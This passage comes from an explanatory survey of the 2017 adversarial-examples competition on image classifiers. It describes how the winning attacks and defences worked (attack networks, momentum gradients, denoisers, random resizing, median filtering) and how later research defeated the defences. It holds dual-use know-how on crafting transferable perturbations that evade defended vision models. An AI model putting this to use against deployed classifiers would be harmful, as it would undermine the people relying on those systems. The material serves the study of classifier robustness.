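Akiba describes the training as a repeated cycle. The attack network alters an image, and an existing classifier labels the result. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, then computes how each colour value affects the classifier's loss. An ordinary gradient attack would use these gradients to change the image. iwiwi instead continued backpropagation into the attack network and adjusted that network's weights to make its later alterations more effective, leaving the classifier unchanged.

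The team iwiwi took its basic idea from Adversarial Transformation Networks, a method that Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer published in 2017, and acknowledges this in the notes to its code. Baluja and Fischer trained their network to keep the changes small, whereas iwiwi set a hard limit of ε. iwiwi also used a much larger network and far more computing power.

To make the attack transfer, iwiwi trained it to maximise the summed loss of eight public classifiers. Four were ordinary networks (ResNet-50, VGG16, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2). The other four were the adversarially trained Inception v3 and the three ensemble-trained networks.

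The varying limit, ε, was another problem. The simple solution of multiplying network outputs between −1 and 1 by ε produces the same pattern at every limit, only fainter or stronger, because the network doesn't receive ε as an input. iwiwi gave its network 13 separate outputs, one for each whole number from 4 to 16, so that it could learn a different perturbation for each limit. For a contest image, these outputs total about 3.5 million numbers. The organisers used only 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the other nine outputs were not used in the final.

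Along with the photograph, the attack network received what the team called gradient hints. These were gradients from the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, the strongest defence that anyone could download. The program had to run backwards through Inception ResNet v2 to compute them, so Akiba's statement that the attack needed only forward calculation can't be quite right. After that, it needed only one forward pass through the attack network. Most rivals ran forwards and backwards through several networks at every step, which explains why iwiwi's program was so much faster.

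Training took the most computation, and iwiwi used 128 graphics processors for it. The attack network was larger than the classifiers, so each processor had memory for only a few images at a time. The team used ChainerMN, Preferred Networks' software for distributed training, to divide both the images and the classifiers among the processors. The work began as a side project, but by the end it took up almost all of the team's working hours.

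The trained network cancelled out fine texture, such as a panda's fur, and added patterns that looked like jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers labelled the resulting images as jigsaw puzzles, which is one of the ImageNet classes. The team had not aimed for this label, since the training rewarded any wrong one. The pattern possibly emerged because a single network had to handle every photograph, which favours a pattern that works on almost any picture.

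iwiwi's attack came first in the PageRank-style ranking, but at least one defence limited it to 13.5%. A follow-up contest in 2018 offers a possible explanation. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report that they came second and third in its non-targeted track with attack networks of the same general kind. They trained one against Inception v3 alone and tested it on two ensemble-trained networks, which it fooled on 58% and 47% of images, compared with 13% and 11% for TSAIL's momentum method. Adding random noise to the altered images during training raised the rates to 83% and 80%.

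But enlarging the altered images, shrinking them and restoring their original size cut the success rate on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 from 93% to 34%. The momentum method's success rate fell much less, from 38% to 25%. If iwiwi's patterns were as sensitive to resizing, a defence that resized its input could have removed most of their effect.

### Common features and later use

| Non-targeted attack | Networks attacked | Work per image | Main aid to transfer |
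|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 8 | 10 gradient steps | Momentum |
| Sangxia | 7 | Gradient steps on a hand-tuned schedule | Random projective transformations |
| iwiwi | 8 | A gradient hint and one forward pass | Training across many images |
| toshi_k | 3 | 15 gradient steps | Smoothed gradients |

All four attacks used the three networks that toshi_k chose, so a defence that relied on one of these without further protection faced four attacks prepared against its exact weights. TSAIL, Huang and toshi_k computed a new series of gradients for every photograph. iwiwi did most of the computation in advance, which made its attack fast to run but tied it to the classifiers and limits the team chose for training.

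Most of these ideas are still in use. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks. Their benchmark uses TSAIL's momentum method as the default base for most other techniques, with the same 10 steps of 1.6 colour levels. By itself the method is now weak, with an average success rate of 38.3% over 13 classifiers, compared with 91.2% for the best attack that transforms its input.

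Wang and colleagues call the random resizing attack from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* the first input-transformation attack, although Huang had used random transformations in the contest the year before. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) returns to perspective changes, which are projective transformations like Huang's. Smoothed gradients still help mainly against defended classifiers. Attack networks like iwiwi's remain in use, and the best of them averaged 75.1%.

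*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes combining ensembles with momentum and input transformations as common practice, and identifies the computation required as the main limit. Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their view that equal weights are a poor way to combine networks. Only one of the four alternatives they cite beat equal weights on average, by just 0.3 points.

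Targeted attacks still do badly against defences. In the same benchmark, all but one made an adversarially trained classifier output the target label on at most 0.3% of images.

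## How the leading defences worked and how they held up later

Most of the leading defences altered each image to disrupt the attacker's perturbation, then passed the altered image to one or more public networks, usually adversarially trained ones.

### TSAIL: a denoiser guided by features

TSAIL trained a neural network to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it. The network was a U-net, which shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size to preserve fine detail. The obvious way to train it is to make the denoised image x̂ match the original *x* pixel by pixel:

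$$L_{pixel}=\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_1$$

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* reports that the pixel denoiser worked badly against attacks that used the gradients of Inception v3, the classifier it was protecting. At ε = 16, the denoiser removed more than 60% of the noise, but Inception v3 labelled only 13.8% of the images correctly, compared with 14.4% without it. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and near the output it was almost as large as without the denoiser.

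TSAIL therefore compared the classifier's internal responses to the two images:

$$L_{feature}=\lVert f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

Here *f*<sub>l</sub> is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, which represents features of objects more than individual pixels. This change raised accuracy on the same test to 67.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 76.7% to 76.1%.

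A close variant of TSAIL's denoiser, which matched the logits, produced images with more pixel noise than the adversarial images had. It worked partly by adding changes that made the image easier to classify. When TSAIL left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of the training data, accuracy on those classes was still 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without the denoiser.

For the contest, the team trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. It trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once. Two of the classifiers were ensemble-trained (Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2), and two were ordinary (ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101).

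### iyswim: random resizing and padding

The runner-up, iyswim, used an existing model, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, without further training. Its program enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a blank 331-pixel square and flipped it half the time before the model classified it. The program did this 30 times for each image and averaged the predictions.

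An image *r* pixels wide leaves 331 − *r* spare columns to divide between left and right, which allows 331 − *r* + 1 horizontal positions. The same number of vertical positions gives the formula from Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*:

$$N(r)=(331-r+1)^2$$

A 310-pixel image has 484 possible positions, and a 330-pixel image has four. All 21 sizes together give 3,794 patterns, or 7,588 with flips, so the program tried at most 0.4% of them for any image.

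The team reasoned that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network's weights, and that a small shift or change of scale spoils the fit. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* with 330-pixel images, which have four possible positions in the square. Adversarial examples computed for some positions rarely worked in another. Adding noise, filtering or JPEG compression to the random resizing helped little.

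In the contest, the same network scored 0.773 alone and 0.924 with iyswim's additions, which cut its errors by two-thirds. Both entries used the same weights and faced the same attacks, so the comparison is unusually clean, but it doesn't separate the effect of the random changes from that of averaging 30 predictions.

Rafael Moraes's entry also put random changes before this network. It took the same 17 seconds per batch as the network alone, so it probably made only one prediction per image. It still achieved about two-thirds of iyswim's gain, and its worst-case score was more than twice as high. Tramèr and colleagues describe its method only as random perturbation, so the reason for that strong worst case is unclear.

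### Anil Thomas and Stanford & Suns

Thomas's third-placed defence applied a series of transformations to each image, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, according to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies, while rotation, shifting and zooming move the perturbation relative to the network's filters. Thomas published the code, so later researchers could test the defence.

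Kurakin and colleagues don't describe the fifth-placed defence, from Stanford & Suns, and its method remains untraced.

### erko: median filtering

Berdibekov's fourth-placed defence used a median filter, which replaces each colour value with the median of a small window around it. In a two-by-two window with values of 100, 100, 100 and 116, the median is 100, so the outlier disappears. The program then ran the filtered image through the four public adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions.

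Berdibekov tested this at ε = 16 with a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimisation method. The table shows the error rates of the four networks together.

| Networks used to compute the attack | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The four adversarially trained networks | 100% | 39.4% |
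| Nine networks of both kinds | 99.4% | 43.1% |

The filter greatly reduced errors when the attack used the defence's own networks, but slightly increased them when the attack used other networks. This suggests that it disrupts perturbations fitted to particular weights but does little against those that transfer to other networks. The increase may be partly chance. Every published error rate is a multiple of 1/160, which suggests that the test used only 160 images, so the rise from 28.8% to 35.0% would amount to ten images.

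Berdibekov reports that averaging all four networks gave the best results. But in the published tests, the filtered Inception ResNet v2 alone made fewer errors than the filtered group under every attack. The filter helped adversarially trained networks but made little difference to ordinary ones.

Berdibekov acknowledges that these tests were not quite white-box, since the attacks did not account for the median filter. Smoothed attacks such as toshi_k's could get past the filter because they changed neighbouring pixel values by similar amounts. If all four values in a window rise from 100 to 116, the median also rises to 116 and the perturbation survives.

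### The shared public weights

iyswim, erko and Moraes all relied on public networks that most of the leading attackers also used. toshi-k worked on both sides with the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. When a batch seemed to contain attacks on this network, toshi-k's defence averaged eight predictions from flipped and slightly shifted copies, and otherwise only two.

Xie and colleagues, the iyswim team, regarded their entry as a defence against white-box attacks because, they note, almost all the top attack teams considered its underlying model. That description is only partly right, because the attackers had the model's weights but did not know about the random resizing and padding.

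The contest therefore tested whether an unexpected change to the image could protect a network that attackers already had, and iyswim's change usually did. TSAIL had a further advantage because no attacker had seen the newly trained weights of its denoisers.

### Attacks that know the defence

An attacker who knows the transformation can include it when computing the gradient. Xie and colleagues tested attackers who prepared for one pattern of resizing and padding, or for several typical ones, and concluded that such attackers "still cannot break this defense completely in practice". But a perturbation computed for a few fixed patterns can overfit to them, just as an ordinary attack overfits to one network.

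In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead optimised their attack over the whole range of random patterns and reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by this method to 0%.

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, ran a similar test on 1,000 images from the competition. They attacked an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 with ten gradient steps, averaging 100 gradients at each step when the defence was random. The table shows how many images the network still labelled correctly.

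| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |

Random resizing and padding gave no protection at ε = 4, the smallest limit in the contest. iyswim's actual entry used the ensemble-trained version of this network, which by itself labelled only 5.8% of images correctly at that limit.

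TSAIL's own "white-box" tests were easier than true white-box tests because the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the proper term is an oblivious attack. The denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker who has it can compute gradients through both networks together. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports that attacks with full knowledge of both reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

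The TSAIL team considered white-box attacks less likely in practical systems and defences against black-box attacks more desirable. This argument is fair for the contest results, since no attacker there had the finished programs. It does not support iyswim's claim about attackers who know of the randomisation, or TSAIL's claim of greater robustness to white-box attacks. It also leaves open how the defences would do against better black-box attacks.

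### Stronger transfer attacks

Even the contest's own attacks look more dangerous when the weak entries are excluded. Zhang and Liang ran the top three non-targeted attacks against the top three defences at ε = 8. The table shows the defences' accuracy.

| Defence | TSAIL's attack | Sangxia's attack | Stanford & Suns' attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 87.3% | 44.1% | 33.8% | 55.1% |
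| iyswim | 57.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 49.8% |
| Anil Thomas | 54.7% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 47.8% |

All three defences averaged above 91% in the contest but only about half here. TSAIL's defence did well only against TSAIL's own attack. Zhang and Liang suggest that the team had trained the denoiser to remove that attack in particular. The other two defences had nearly the same results, although they changed the images in different ways.

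Zhang and Liang's own defence added random noise and then reduced each image to ten colours. It averaged 72.4% against these attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 97.1% to 88.6%.

The next test was an attack from the input-diversity paper, which all five members of the iyswim team helped write. The attack adapted their defence by randomly resizing and padding the image, with a probability of 0.4, before computing the gradient at each step. Otherwise it followed TSAIL's winning attack, with momentum and the same eight networks.

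The paper reports an average success rate of 73.0% for its new attack, compared with 66.4% for its own run of TSAIL's contest-winning attack. Three of the six targets were public networks whose gradients the attacks had used, so success against them was nearly certain. Against the three contest defences alone, the averages were 51.4% and 35.7%, which widens the new attack's lead from 6.6 to 15.7 percentage points.

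In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) combined random resizing and smoothed gradients with two new techniques. Their attack computed each gradient at the point towards which momentum was moving the image, and it averaged gradients over five copies of the image at different brightness levels.

The next table gives success rates against the three contest defences. The 2018 tests used the contest's mixture of ε values, while the 2019 tests used ε = 16 throughout, so rows from different years are not directly comparable.

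| Attack | Year of test | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2018 | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 2018 | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% |
| Momentum | 2019 | 36.9% | 29.3% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| Random resizing and smoothed gradients | 2019 | 84.8% | 75.3% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| The full attack by Lin and colleagues | 2019 | 96.1% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% |

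Lin and colleagues report an average of 90.3%, which also covers three newer defences.

TSAIL's defence went from the most resistant of the three in 2018 to the least resistant in 2019. Smoothed gradients are the most likely cause, since random resizing had added only five points against the defence the year before. The TSAIL team had warned that the denoiser's ability depended on the range of attacks in its training data. It had probably learned to remove grainy noise but not broad patches.

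iyswim's defence lost its advantage in a different way. In the same 2019 experiments, the full attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 90.3% of images without any added protection, and iyswim's version of it on 91.3%. The resizing and padding that had cut the network's errors by two-thirds in the contest no longer helped. They had worked by spoiling perturbations fitted to particular weights and positions, and the new attack relied on neither.

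Lin and colleagues computed these images using only four ordinary networks, so keeping the adversarially trained weights private would not have stopped the attack.
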